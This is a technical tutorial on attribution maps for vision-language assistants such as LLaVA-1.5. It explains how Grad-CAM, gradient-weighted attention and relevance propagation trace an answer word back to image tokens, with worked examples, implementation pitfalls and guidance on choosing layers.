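# Tracing a vision-language assistant's answer back to the image with Grad-CAM, gradient-weighted attention and relevance propagation

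## The path from image pixels to an answer word

A vision-language assistant is a model that takes an image and some text and writes text in reply. Given a photograph of a street and the question "What color is the bus?", it may answer "red". The model could have based this answer on the bus, on a red shop sign behind the bus, or just on the many mentions of red buses in the text it learned from, and we cannot tell which from the word alone. To find out, researchers compute an attribution map, which scores each part of the image by how much it supported the word. Most tools display these scores as a heat map.

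Grad-CAM, gradient-weighted attention and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produce such maps with a backward pass, which starts at the model's score for the word and works back through the layers toward the image. The operations it passes through depend on how the model computed the word.

### From pixels to image tokens

Much of the research in this area uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model, as its test case. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model, which has three parts. The vision encoder is CLIP ViT-L, a transformer already trained to match images with their captions. A small two-layer network, the projector, connects the encoder to the language model, Vicuna, which has 7 or 13 billion parameters.

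The software first crops and resizes the image to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into square patches, 14 pixels on a side. Since 336 / 14 = 24, this gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total, as *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes. Each patch starts as 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 color values. The encoder turns these values into a vector, then passes the vectors for all the patches through 24 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). In these layers, every patch can exchange information with every other patch, so the output vector at the bus's position also carries information about the street around it.

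The projector then maps each patch vector into the space where the language model keeps its word vectors. In the first LLaVA this step was a single matrix, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) writes as

$$H_v = W Z_v,$$

with $Z_v$ the patch vectors and $H_v$ the result. LLaVA-1.5 replaces $W$ with its two-layer network. The outputs are the image tokens. There are still 576 of them, in the same order as the patches, which makes it possible to draw a map at all: counting from zero, image token 100 belongs to row 4, column 4 of the grid (100 = 4 × 24 + 4). Other models have a coarser correspondence. In Qwen3-VL, as the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes, the projector merges each 2 by 2 block of features into one image token.

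### From image tokens to the target logit

The language model receives one sequence, with the image tokens before the question. A causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, so information can flow from the image tokens to the question tokens but not back. In LLaVA, the image tokens' vectors are the same whatever the user asks. The model can therefore select the parts of the image relevant to the question only at later positions in the sequence.

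At each position $i$ the model keeps a running vector $h_i$, the residual stream. Every layer $\ell$ adds two things to it:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}.$$

Here $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the attention block and $f_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the feed-forward block. Each block adds its output to the old vector instead of overwriting it.

Attention is the one place where information moves between positions. For each pair of positions the model computes an attention weight, and for each position that it reads from, a value vector:

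$$\alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad a_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

The query $q_i$ and key $k_j$ are linear functions of the block's inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$, and $d_k$ is the number of components in each. Position $i$ receives a weighted sum of the value vectors from all positions. The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight on position $j$'s value vector, and the weights for each $i$ add up to 1. A real layer runs many such heads in parallel and sums their outputs.

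Attention weights alone are not a reliable map, because an image token can have a large weight and contribute little to the answer. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that some image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B draw high attention in the same places whatever the word, including places unrelated to it. When they masked these tokens, the model's performance hardly changed.

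The feed-forward block works on one position at a time:

$$f_i = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 x_i),$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. It transforms what a position already holds and brings in nothing from elsewhere. (Vicuna uses a variant that multiplies in a second branch, a gate.)

Before each block reads the residual stream, a normalization layer rescales the vector. The vision encoder uses LayerNorm and Vicuna uses RMSNorm:

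$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{s^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta, \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

In these formulas, $\mu$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the vector's $d$ entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation of the vector's entries, while RMSNorm divides by their root mean square. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\epsilon$ left out, RMSNorm turns (3, 4) and (6, 8) into the same vector, about (0.85, 1.13). Papers on these models often omit the normalization layers from their equations, but a backward pass has to go through them.

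After the last layer the model compares the vector at the final position $N$ with a stored vector $e_c$ for every word piece $c$ in its vocabulary:

$$s_c = e_c \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(h_N^{L}).$$

A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The model picks a word piece, appends it to the sequence and repeats the whole computation for the next one. The answer token is the word piece being explained, and its score $s_c$ is the target logit. The model predicts the answer token at position $N$, which holds the token just before the answer.

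### Gradients, and what the three families do with them

The gradient of the target logit with respect to some number $x$ inside the model, $\partial s_c / \partial x$, measures how much the logit would change per unit if $x$ moved very slightly. This is sensitivity, and sensitivity differs from contribution: the logit may react strongly to an input that happens to be zero and so adds nothing. Gradient times input corrects for that. For image token $i$, with entries $x_{ik}$, the score is

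$$R_i = \sum_k x_{ik}\, \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x_{ik}}.$$

Gradient-times-input scores each value by multiplying it by the logit's gradient with respect to that value, then adds up the scores. For $s = 2x_1 - x_2$ at $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 4$, the gradients are 2 and −1, so the scores are 6 and −4, which sum to 2, the value of $s$. The scores always sum to the function's value when the function is linear, but they may not when it multiplies inputs together. For $s = x_1 x_2$ at $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 2$, both scores are 6, so they sum to 12, although $s$ is only 6. Attention contains many such products because it multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. Much of the disagreement between methods is about how to handle these products.

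Grad-CAM takes the feature channels of one chosen layer, weights each by its average gradient, sums them and keeps the positive part. Gradient-weighted attention, which Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf published in 2021, multiplies attention weights by their gradients, keeps the positive part and accumulates the result over the layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward from the target logit, dividing it among the inputs of each operation by fixed rules. Its main version for transformers is AttnLRP, from 2024.

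### Two routes from the image to the answer

Position $N$ can get information from the image directly, by attending to the image tokens, or indirectly, by attending to question tokens that have already taken in image information. A method that measures only the direct route misses whatever arrives through the question tokens, so it matters how much information each route carries.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues studied this in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (CVPR 2025). They took about 5,500 image-question pairs of six types from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, and kept for each model only the questions it answered correctly. They then cut attention links between chosen groups of positions, in a sliding window of nine layers, and recorded the relative change in the probability of the correct answer. Their main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B,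 which has 40 layers.

In the middle layers, cutting the link from the question to the last position lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30% on questions that offer a choice between two attributes. Cutting the link from the image to the last position did almost nothing and only slightly affected one question type ("Where in the image is the dog?"). Cutting the link from the image to the question tokens lowered the probability most, by about 60% on average in roughly the first four layers. Cutting it around layer 10 lowered the probability by about 21% on four of the six question types and by less on the two that involve comparison or logic. The researchers then split the image tokens by whether they overlapped the objects in the question. The early drop came mostly from patches outside the objects and the later one mostly from the objects' own patches, which suggests that the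 question tokens first take in the scene and then the relevant object. The supplement to the 2024 preprint of *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports the same overall pattern in three more LLaVA models, though the first drop is somewhat smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Other experiments suggest that the model uses both the detour through the prompt's tokens and a direct path from the image. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) asked InternVL2-76B to describe images and compared the objects in its descriptions before and after cutting links. When the model had no direct access to the image during writing, the agreement (an F1 score, where 1 is perfect) was 0.4. When the prompt's tokens were cut off from the image instead, it was zero. The prompt's tokens therefore hold a summary that the model needs, but the summary leaves out a good deal, and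 Kaduri and colleagues found that fine detail comes straight from the image tokens. Neo and colleagues also found some direct reading in LLaVA-1.5-7B. When they cut the last position off from an object's tokens and their immediate neighbors in all layers, the model kept 67% of its original performance at naming the object.

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) describe a deeper problem with cutting links in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. If the answer survives the cut, the model can do without that link, but it may still use the link when nobody interferes. They instead left all links in place, overwrote the vectors at the text positions with vectors from a run on a different image, and checked which image the answer followed. For Qwen3-VL-4B on photographs, answers to "what is this?" followed the image tokens 97% of the time, while answers about the relation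 between two objects followed the text positions 91% of the time. Listing the possible answers in the prompt also shifted object recognition toward the text route. Three of the six question types in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues list the options, which may partly explain why the direct route seemed to carry so little information there.

The model probably uses both routes, in proportions that depend on the task and the prompt. A backward pass therefore has to follow every position in the sequence, including those of the question.

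### Where the trace can stop

The trace can stop at the image tokens in the language model's input. *LVLM-Interpret* (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024) does this in its case study of LLaVA-1.5-7B, although the tool can also continue into the vision encoder. For this model, the result is a 24 by 24 grid of 576 scores. The software interpolates the grid to cover the image, which produces the smooth contours in the picture.

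Such a map shows which image tokens the language model relied on, but not strictly which part of the image, because the encoder has already mixed information between patches. In practice, a token's position is a decent guide, at least for objects. Neo and colleagues replaced an object's tokens and their immediate neighbors (33 tokens on average) with a mean token, and LLaVA-1.5 then got 87% of its previously correct answers about the object wrong. Replacing 40 random tokens instead made none of those answers wrong.

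In Qwen3-VL and other newer models that follow a design called DeepStack, image features enter the language model at several deeper layers as well as at the input. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recolored an object at only one of these entry points and checked whether the answer followed the original color or the new one. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, recoloring at the input changed 65–74% of the answers about the object, and recoloring at the later entry points changed none. In the original DeepStack model, recoloring at the input changed 5% of the answers and recoloring at the later entry points changed 63%, so a map that traces the answer only to the input would miss most of the evidence in that model.

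The backward pass can instead continue through the projector and the vision encoder to the pixels. The map then shows which pixels the word depended on, regardless of which image tokens carried their influence. This is closer to what most people think a heat map means, but the extra layers add a lot of noise.

### Three scores for judging a map

A map can look convincing and be wrong, so researchers score it. For the deletion score they remove image parts in order, starting with the part that the map ranks highest, and track the likelihood of the answer. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, use the average likelihood per token of the model's original response,

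$$f(X^{(k)}) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid X^{(k)}, y_{<t})\right),$$

where $X^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ removals and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is the response. For a single answer token this is just its probability. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better. Suppose an image has four parts and the probability goes 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 as they disappear. The area is about 0.28. A worse ranking of the same parts might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and an area of about 0.58. The insertion score runs the other way: it starts from the stripped input, restores the top-ranked parts first and measures how fast the likelihood recovers, so higher is better.

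A localization score compares the map with an outline that a person has drawn around the object that the word names. One simple version is the share of the map's positive relevance that falls inside the outline $B$:

$$\text{Loc} = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} \max(R_i, 0)}{\sum_i \max(R_i, 0)}.$$

Deletion and insertion test whether the model relied on the regions a map highlights, while localization tests whether those regions are where a person would expect the evidence to be. If the assistant answered "red" because of the shop sign rather than the object it was asked about, an accurate map will highlight the sign and score well on deletion but badly on localization.

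## Preparing the model and the quantity to trace back

All three methods need a fixed answer to explain and a single number from which to start the backward pass. Mistakes at this stage rarely cause an error message. The software still draws a plausible heat map, but it explains something other than what we intended.

### Fix the answer, then run it again

Most software switches gradient tracking off while the assistant generates its answer. The usual workaround is to generate the answer once, keep its tokens, and run the whole sequence (image tokens, question and answer) through the model again in one forward pass with gradients on. Because of the causal mask, the second pass gives the same scores as generation did, up to rounding. Yuan and colleagues had the model answer each question once with greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, and then applied every method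 they compared to that same response.

The single pass returns a score for every vocabulary token at every position. The model predicts each token from the position before it, so the target logit for an answer token at position $t$ is at position $t-1$. Suppose the reply contains "a red bus", with "a" at position 620, "red" at 621 and "bus" at 622. The target logit for "red" is at position 620. At position 621, the logit for "red" is the score for writing "red" a second time, and the highest logit is probably the one for "bus".

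As a toy example, suppose the image has only two patches, the painted side of the bus with value 2 and the wheels with value 1. The score for "red" at position 620 is $3x_{\text{side}}$, and the score for "bus" at position 621 is $x_{\text{side}} + 4x_{\text{wheels}}$. Gradient times input gives the side 6 and the wheels 0 for "red", but the side 2 and the wheels 4 for "bus". Someone who reads the highest score one position late and labels the result "red" will conclude that the model judged the color mostly from the wheels. In a long caption, this mistake shifts every map by one word, which is easy to miss because neighboring words often describe the same object.

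People often make this mistake by copying code. The *Quickstart* tutorial for LXT, the code library that AttnLRP's developers maintain, selects the highest logit at the last position. This is correct for the tutorial's example because the prompt stops just before the token of interest. If we append the finished answer without changing that line, the map explains the token predicted after the answer, usually the marker that ends the reply.

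### Which number to trace back

The backward pass can start from the raw logit $s_c$, from the log-probability $\log p_c$, or from the difference $s_c - s_d$ between the answer token and a rival $d$. The gradient of the log-probability shows how the three are related:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial x} = \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \left( \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x} \right).$$

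The log-probability therefore compares the answer token with every alternative, weighting each by its probability. The logit difference compares it with only one alternative, and the raw logit involves no comparison.

This matters whenever part of the image raises the scores of several words together. Take the question "What color is the bus?" and a model that knows only the words "red" and "blue". The image has three parts with one value each: the bus (2), the street (5) and the sky (1). Let the scores be

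$$s_{\text{red}} = 3x_{\text{bus}} + 2x_{\text{street}}, \qquad s_{\text{blue}} = x_{\text{bus}} + 2x_{\text{street}} + 3x_{\text{sky}}.$$

They come to 16 and 15, so the model answers "red" with probability 0.73. Gradient times input then gives these maps:

| Starting number | Bus | Street | Sky | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_{\text{red}}$ | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| $s_{\text{red}} - s_{\text{blue}}$ | 4 | 0 | −3 | 1 |
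| $\log p_{\text{red}}$ | 1.08 | 0 | −0.81 | 0.27 |

The raw logit ranks the street highest. The logit difference scores the street at zero, because the street helps both words equally, and marks the sky as evidence for "blue". With only two words in the vocabulary, the log-probability map is the difference map multiplied by $1 - p_{\text{red}}$, or 0.27, so the two look identical once the software rescales them. They can differ in a real vocabulary, which has many more words.

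A map of the raw logit shows everything that raised the score of "red", including whatever made the model expect a color word at all. A map of the logit difference shows only what made the model choose "red" over the alternative. Both maps are correct, but only the difference map matches the deletion score, which tracks probability. In this example, the probability of "red" stays at 0.73 if we set the street to zero and falls to 0.05 if we set the bus to zero. The raw-logit map ranks the street first, so deleting regions in that order would give a poor score.

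Raw logits also have an arbitrary zero point. The softmax ignores any constant added to all the scores, so a model can prefer "red" at −30 to "blue" at −34. A method that obeys conservation then distributes a total of −30, and much of the evidence for the winning word can come out negative. According to LXT, OpenAI's GPT-2 gives mostly negative logits, and its maps can sometimes flip sign, especially with short prompts. The tutorial's remedy is to start the backward pass with 1 on the chosen token and $-1/N$ on each of the others, where $N$ is the vocabulary size. This traces roughly the chosen logit minus the average logit. The tutorial presents this as equivalent to explaining the softmax output, but the formula above weights each competing token by its probability, so the two roughly agree only when the model spreads its probability evenly. LXT's developers found that the remedy works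 well but had not benchmarked it.

For questions with an obvious rival answer, such as yes/no or multiple choice, the difference is probably the best starting point. "Red rather than blue" and "red rather than orange" can give different maps, so a caption should name both words. Where no rival stands out, the log-probability is a reasonable default, but the weights in the formula sum to $1 - p_c$, so at a probability of 0.999 the gradient may shrink to about a thousandth of its usual size. Rescaling the map restores the size but can't recover digits already lost to rounding.

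The subtraction should come before the backward pass. The order makes no difference for plain gradient times input, but Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted attention discard negative values while computing each map, and subtracting two finished maps cannot recover them.

### Words made of several tokens

Tokenizers often break less common words into pieces. For example, "turquoise" might be split into "tur", "quo" and "ise". Each piece has its own target logit, located one position before it. The first piece depends most on the image, because the model chooses the color when it writes "tur". The last piece, "ise", is almost determined by the two before it, so a map for "ise" will mostly point back to them.

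The simplest solution is to explain only the word's first piece, provided that it already distinguishes the word from the alternatives. Otherwise, we can add the log-probabilities of the pieces to get the log-probability of the whole word, then run one backward pass from that sum. A nearly certain piece then contributes almost no gradient. With a sum of raw logits, a nearly certain piece like "ise" would count as much as "tur".

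Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, handle split words differently. For each piece, they compute the overlap with the annotated object, then keep the highest value. This rule scores methods on a benchmark but doesn't produce a map of the whole word. It is also generous, since a method needs to get only one piece right.

The token's vocabulary number should come from the generated sequence. Many tokenizers have separate entries for "red" with and without a leading space, so looking the word up on its own may return the wrong one.

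### Letting gradients reach the image tokens

Token IDs are integers, so they have no gradient. LXT therefore looks up the token embeddings, turns on gradient tracking for them, and passes them to the model instead of the IDs. This is harder with an image. In the Hugging Face forum post *Integrated gradients for explainability of VLMs*, Nico reported being unable to give a LLaVA model pixel values and input embeddings together. One workaround is to run the vision encoder and projector separately, insert the image tokens into the sequence by hand, and pass the result to the model. Another is to run the model normally and keep the gradient at the projector's output. The second is safer for DeepStack models such as Qwen3-VL, because a hand-built input sequence leaves out the image features that enter at later layers.

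Key-value caching must be off. With caching on, the model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens during generation and computes only the newest position at each step. A backward pass from that step stops at the stored keys and values, because the software has no record of how the image produced them.

Methods that use attention weights also need an attention implementation that returns them. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* lists the implementations available in its Transformers library, which users select with the `attn_implementation` setting. The fast ones, such as FlashAttention and PyTorch's built-in SDPA, compute attention in small blocks and never keep the full table of weights, so they don't return it, as Li and colleagues note. Gradient-weighted attention therefore needs the slower "eager" implementation, which computes the whole table. Grad-CAM on a layer's output vectors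 doesn't need it, and neither does AttnLRP, because LXT can apply AttnLRP's attention rules to the inputs and outputs of the fast kernel.

Storing all the attention weights takes a lot of memory. A 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 32 × 32 × 3,000², or about 9.2 billion, attention weights for a sequence of 3,000 tokens. At two bytes each, they take up 18 GB, and their gradients take up another 18 GB. For 700 tokens, the weights take up only about 1 GB.

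Changing the attention implementation can also change the model's output. In the discussion *Output logits differ significantly for differenet attn_implementations on image inputs*, users of Qwen2.5-VL reported that the logits differed between implementations, and also changed when they requested attention weights. One user suspected that this request makes the library switch to eager attention. Some of these differences may be rounding, but there has been at least one bug. The commit *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True*, shown on SemanticDiff, fixed the attention mask in Llama and several related models and added tests that the SDPA and eager outputs match.

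Precision is the other common source of trouble. The 16-bit format float16 cannot represent positive numbers much below 0.00000006, so smaller gradients become zero. The alternative, bfloat16, has a far wider range but keeps only two or three significant digits, so 256 + 1 gives 256. LXT runs the model in bfloat16 and converts the products of gradient and input to 32 bits before adding them up. The library also works on models with weights compressed to 4 bits, and its tutorial advises keeping the relevance in bfloat16. The resulting map explains the compressed model, whose answer may differ from the original's.

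### Memory and time

Two settings save memory without changing the map. The first turns off parameter gradients, which the map doesn't need. This saves 14 GB for 7 billion parameters at two bytes each. The second, gradient checkpointing, discards most intermediate results during the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. According to LXT, this adds the computation of a second forward pass, but memory then grows with the square root of the number of layers rather than linearly. The Transformers library allows checkpointing only in training mode, which also turns on dropout, the random zeroing of values that some models use in training. LXT's patch sets the dropout rate to zero, which users without the patch have to do by hand.

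Long sequences still need a lot of GPU memory. Using a 96 GB GPU, Yuan and colleagues measured memory use at about 3,000 tokens. AttnLRP took 87 GB, too much for an 80 GB card, while their own method, VTRACE, which needs no backward pass, took 31 GB.

Running time depends mainly on how many tokens we want to explain. *AttnLRP* (2024) reports that the method needs about as much computation as a single backward pass for each target, so making a separate map for each token of a 100-token answer takes 100 backward passes. One pass from the sum of all the targets is much faster, but it gives a single map for the whole answer.

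In *FastRM*, Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2024) timed gradient-weighted attention on LLaVA-1.5-7B with one A100 GPU. Ten output tokens took about 15 seconds and 100 took about 14 minutes, or 56 times as long. They then trained a small network to predict the maps from the model's last hidden states, which cut the time for 100 tokens to 0.35 seconds and reduced memory use by 44% on average. The network's maps only approximate the originals, and did somewhat worse when the researchers masked the top-ranked patches and measured the drop in accuracy.

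### Checks before reading a map

Four quick checks catch most of these faults:

1. Run the untouched model and the instrumented one on the same sequence and compare the target logits. LRP patches change only the backward pass, so the scores should agree up to rounding. In bfloat16 a logit near 20 moves in steps of 0.125, so a gap of that size is harmless, while a gap of 2 is not.
2. For a greedy answer, confirm that the highest score at position $t-1$ belongs to the token at $t$, for every token in the answer. This catches off-by-one errors and prompts that differ from the one used in generation.
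3. Look at the gradient at the image tokens. LLaVA-1.5 should have 576 rows of finite numbers, and they should not all be zero. A missing gradient means that something cut the path, often a cache or a block of code that switches gradients off.
4. In 32-bit precision, and before applying any LRP patch, change one image token slightly and compare the change in the logit with the change that the gradient predicts.

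### Code and licenses

Chefer, Gur and Wolf published their code under the MIT license, which allows commercial use. The Ecosyste.ms entry for the repository, *hila-chefer/transformer-mm-explainability*, lists examples for LXMERT, VisualBERT, DETR, CLIP and ViT, and dates the last change to August 2023. None of these models generates free-form answers as LLaVA does, so using the code on an assistant takes some adaptation. Intel Labs adapted it for LLaVA in LVLM-Interpret. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues link to the code and a demo from their project page, and describe the tool as applicable to any assistant with a transformer language model.

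LXT is the main library for AttnLRP. According to LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, version 2.1 supports LLaMA 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers, as well as Qwen 3 with a known fault. Vicuna derives from LLaMA, so the LLaMA patch should fit the language model in LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA's CLIP encoder probably needs its own patch, because the vision transformer LXT lists is the torchvision one. The developers tested version 2.1 with Transformers 4.52.4 and PyTorch 2.6.0. It is safest to install those versions, because the developers warn that updates to Transformers break dependencies, and Hugging Face's documentation has since reached version 5.12.

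LXT is listed under the BSD 3-Clause license, with a note that LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific purposes. The standard BSD 3-Clause text permits commercial use and doesn't mention patents, so the restriction presumably comes from the patent. If so, it could also apply to a company that writes its own LRP code, and such a company should settle the question with the patent's owners first.

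## Grad-CAM: which layer to read and what the map then means

Grad-CAM is the simplest of the three methods because it needs only one backward pass and the vectors of one layer. Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for convolutional networks, where people usually read the last convolutional layer. A vision-language assistant has dozens of layers, and the choice of layer determines what the map means. Even a correctly computed map is blank at the last layer, which is the most obvious one to choose.

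### From convolutional channels to image tokens

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each place. Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient over the grid. Cheng, Zhao and Lin (2025), in *Benchmarking Performance, Explainability, and Evaluation Strategies of Vision-Language Models for Surgery*, give the standard formula, which in this notation is

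$$w_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}, \qquad M(i,j) = \max\!\Big(0, \sum_k w_k A_k(i,j)\Big),$$

where $A_k(i,j)$ is the value of channel $k$ at row $i$, column $j$ of an $H \times W$ grid.

For image tokens, we treat the entries of each token's vector as the channels and the $n$ tokens as the grid cells:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x_{ik}}, \qquad M_i = \max\!\Big(0, \sum_k w_k x_{ik}\Big).$$

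Suppose an image has four tokens with two channels each, and the target logit is $s_{\text{red}} = 4x_{\text{bus},1} - 2x_{\text{street},2}$. The channel weights are $w_1 = 4/4 = 1$ and $w_2 = -2/4 = -0.5$.

| Token | Values | Gradients | Grad-CAM sum | Final map | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 2, 1 | 4, 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Sign | 4, 0 | 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Street | 1, 3 | 0, −2 | −0.5 | 0 | −6 |
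| Sky | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The sign is the brightest spot on the map, yet the logit doesn't depend on it. Zeroing the sign's vector leaves the logit at 2, while zeroing the bus's vector lowers it to −6. Grad-CAM ranks the sign first because channel 1 affects the logit at the bus and has a high activation at the sign.

### Why averaging suits tokens less well

In some convolutional networks, averaging the gradient over the grid loses no information. Grad-CAM's predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM), works on networks that average each channel over the grid and pass the averages to a linear classifier. If the classifier's weight for channel $k$ is $u_k$, the gradient is $u_k/(HW)$ at every position, so averaging does not change it. Grad-CAM then gives the same map as CAM, up to a constant factor. In other convolutional networks, the average is an approximation.

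A language model doesn't pool its image tokens in this way. Each later position attends to some tokens more than others, and each attention head applies its own value matrix to them. A channel can therefore matter a lot at one token and not at all at the next, as in the example. Increasing a channel can also raise the answer's score at one token and lower it at another. If the gradients at two tokens are +3 and −3, they average to zero and the channel drops out of the map.

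The cutoff at zero is also harder to justify. Convolutional channels usually come out of a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so a zero means the pattern is absent. Entries in the residual stream can be positive or negative, and a vector of zeros doesn't represent an empty patch. A channel weight of −0.5 multiplied by an entry of −4 adds 2 to a token's score, but it is hard to say what feature the token has.

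An alternative is to weight each token by its own gradient instead of the average. This is gradient times input, shown in the last column of the table. Layer-CAM, a variant from 2021, does something similar but keeps only the positive gradients. Single-token gradients can be noisy, and averaging smooths them. Computing both maps takes little extra compute because they use the same backward pass. If they disagree badly, the bright regions in the averaged map probably come more from the averaging than from what the model used.

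### Four places to attach it

The gradient of the target logit with respect to a chosen tensor includes the effect of every path from that tensor to the logit, but excludes information that reaches the logit by other routes. The choice of tensor therefore determines which part of the model's use of the image the map covers.

**Vision encoder features.** A map read from the vision encoder covers everything the language model does with the image. The encoder's last layer doesn't work for this in LLaVA-1.5, which takes its patch vectors from the 23rd of the encoder's 24 layers (the `vision_feature_layer` setting is −2). The 24th layer may still run, but the language model never receives its output, so the software returns no gradient for it.

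The output of layer 23 also has 577 vectors, because CLIP puts a class token, which summarizes the whole image, before the 576 patches. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a setting for this extra token, `num_additional_image_tokens`. We have to drop the first vector before arranging the scores in a grid. Dropping the last one would also leave 576 scores, but each patch's score would appear in the next patch's position.

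**Projector output.** These vectors are the image tokens themselves, so a map read here covers both the direct route to the answer and the route through the question. In the first LLaVA, with its single-matrix projector $h = Wz$, this map is the same as the one from the encoder features. If the channel weights at the projector output are $w$, those at the encoder features are $W^\top w$, and

$$(W^\top w) \cdot z = w \cdot (Wz) = w \cdot h.$$

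A bias term in the projector would add the same constant to every token's score. LLaVA-1.5's projector has a nonlinearity between its two layers, so the two maps can differ.

**Decoder states at the image positions.** After layer $\ell$ of the language model, the gradient at the image positions reflects only the information that other positions take from them in later layers. The map therefore omits what the question tokens have already taken from the image. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, a map from layer 20 would miss most of this transfer, which the link-cutting experiments in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* located in the first few layers and around layer 10.

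People still read middle layers, because the gradient has passed through fewer layers by then and the vectors tend to be easier to relate to objects. In *Diffusion-CAM*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a range of layers and chose an intermediate block as a compromise between spatial detail and integration of image and text. They worked on diffusion assistants, which fill in the words of a reply in parallel over several steps, so they also had to choose a step. They accept only steps at which the hidden states still include every image token, which for LaViDa means only the first. Anyone who picks a layer this way should do so on images that are not in the final evaluation, and remember that a localization score favors maps that match human expectations.

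**Attention weights.** Some researchers also use the name Grad-CAM for an attention map multiplied by its gradient. For position $N$ and image token $j$ the score is

$$\max\!\left(0,\; \alpha_{Nj}\, \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial \alpha_{Nj}}\right),$$

which we then average over the heads. This involves no channels, so the problem of averaging gradients over tokens doesn't arise. But the map covers only what position $N$ takes directly from the image in one layer. To include the route through the question, we have to combine attention maps from many positions and layers, as gradient-weighted attention does.

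### Why the last layer gives a blank map

The target logit is $s_c = e_c \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(h_N^L)$. The only final-layer vector in this formula is the one at position $N$. The image positions have final-layer vectors too, but the logit doesn't depend on them, so

$$\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial h_i^L} = 0 \quad \text{for every image position } i.$$

All the channel weights are then zero, and so is the map. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) likewise points out that, in training, the usual next-word loss has zero gradient at the final-layer image tokens and can reach them only through attention in earlier computation.

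At the input to the last layer, the gradient is no longer zero, because position $N$ can still attend to the image positions. Let $g$ be the gradient of $s_c$ with respect to the attention block's output at position $N$. For one head, the gradient at the normalized input $x_j$ of image token $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x_j} = \alpha_{Nj}\left[\, W_V^\top W_O^\top g \;+\; \big((v_j - \bar v)\cdot W_O^\top g\big)\, \frac{W_K^\top q_N}{\sqrt{d_k}} \,\right], \qquad \bar v = \sum_m \alpha_{Nm} v_m.$$

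Here $W_K$ is the matrix that produces the keys. The first term comes from the change in the token's value vector, and the second from the change in its key, which alters how much attention the token receives. Both terms are multiplied by the attention weight $\alpha_{Nj}$, so with everything else equal, a token with a weight of 0.001 gets a hundredth of the gradient of one with a weight of 0.1.

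The input to the last layer is therefore the last usable point, but a map from there covers only what position $N$ takes directly from the image in that layer. A few tokens with high attention weights also dominate the average gradient. These may include the tokens that Kang and colleagues found receive high attention regardless of the word.

Within the last layer, it matters exactly which tensor we read. For a 32-layer decoder such as Vicuna-7B:

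| Tensor | Gradient at the image positions |
|---|---|
| Output of layer 31, which is the input to layer 32 | Generally nonzero |
| Output of layer 32's first normalization layer, before attention | Generally nonzero |
| Output of layer 32's second normalization layer, after attention | Zero |
| Output of layer 32 | Zero |
| Output of the final normalization layer | Zero |

After the attention block in layer 32, the feed-forward block works on each position separately, so image positions can no longer affect position $N$. Summing the logits of several answer tokens doesn't change this, because the model predicts all of them from text positions.

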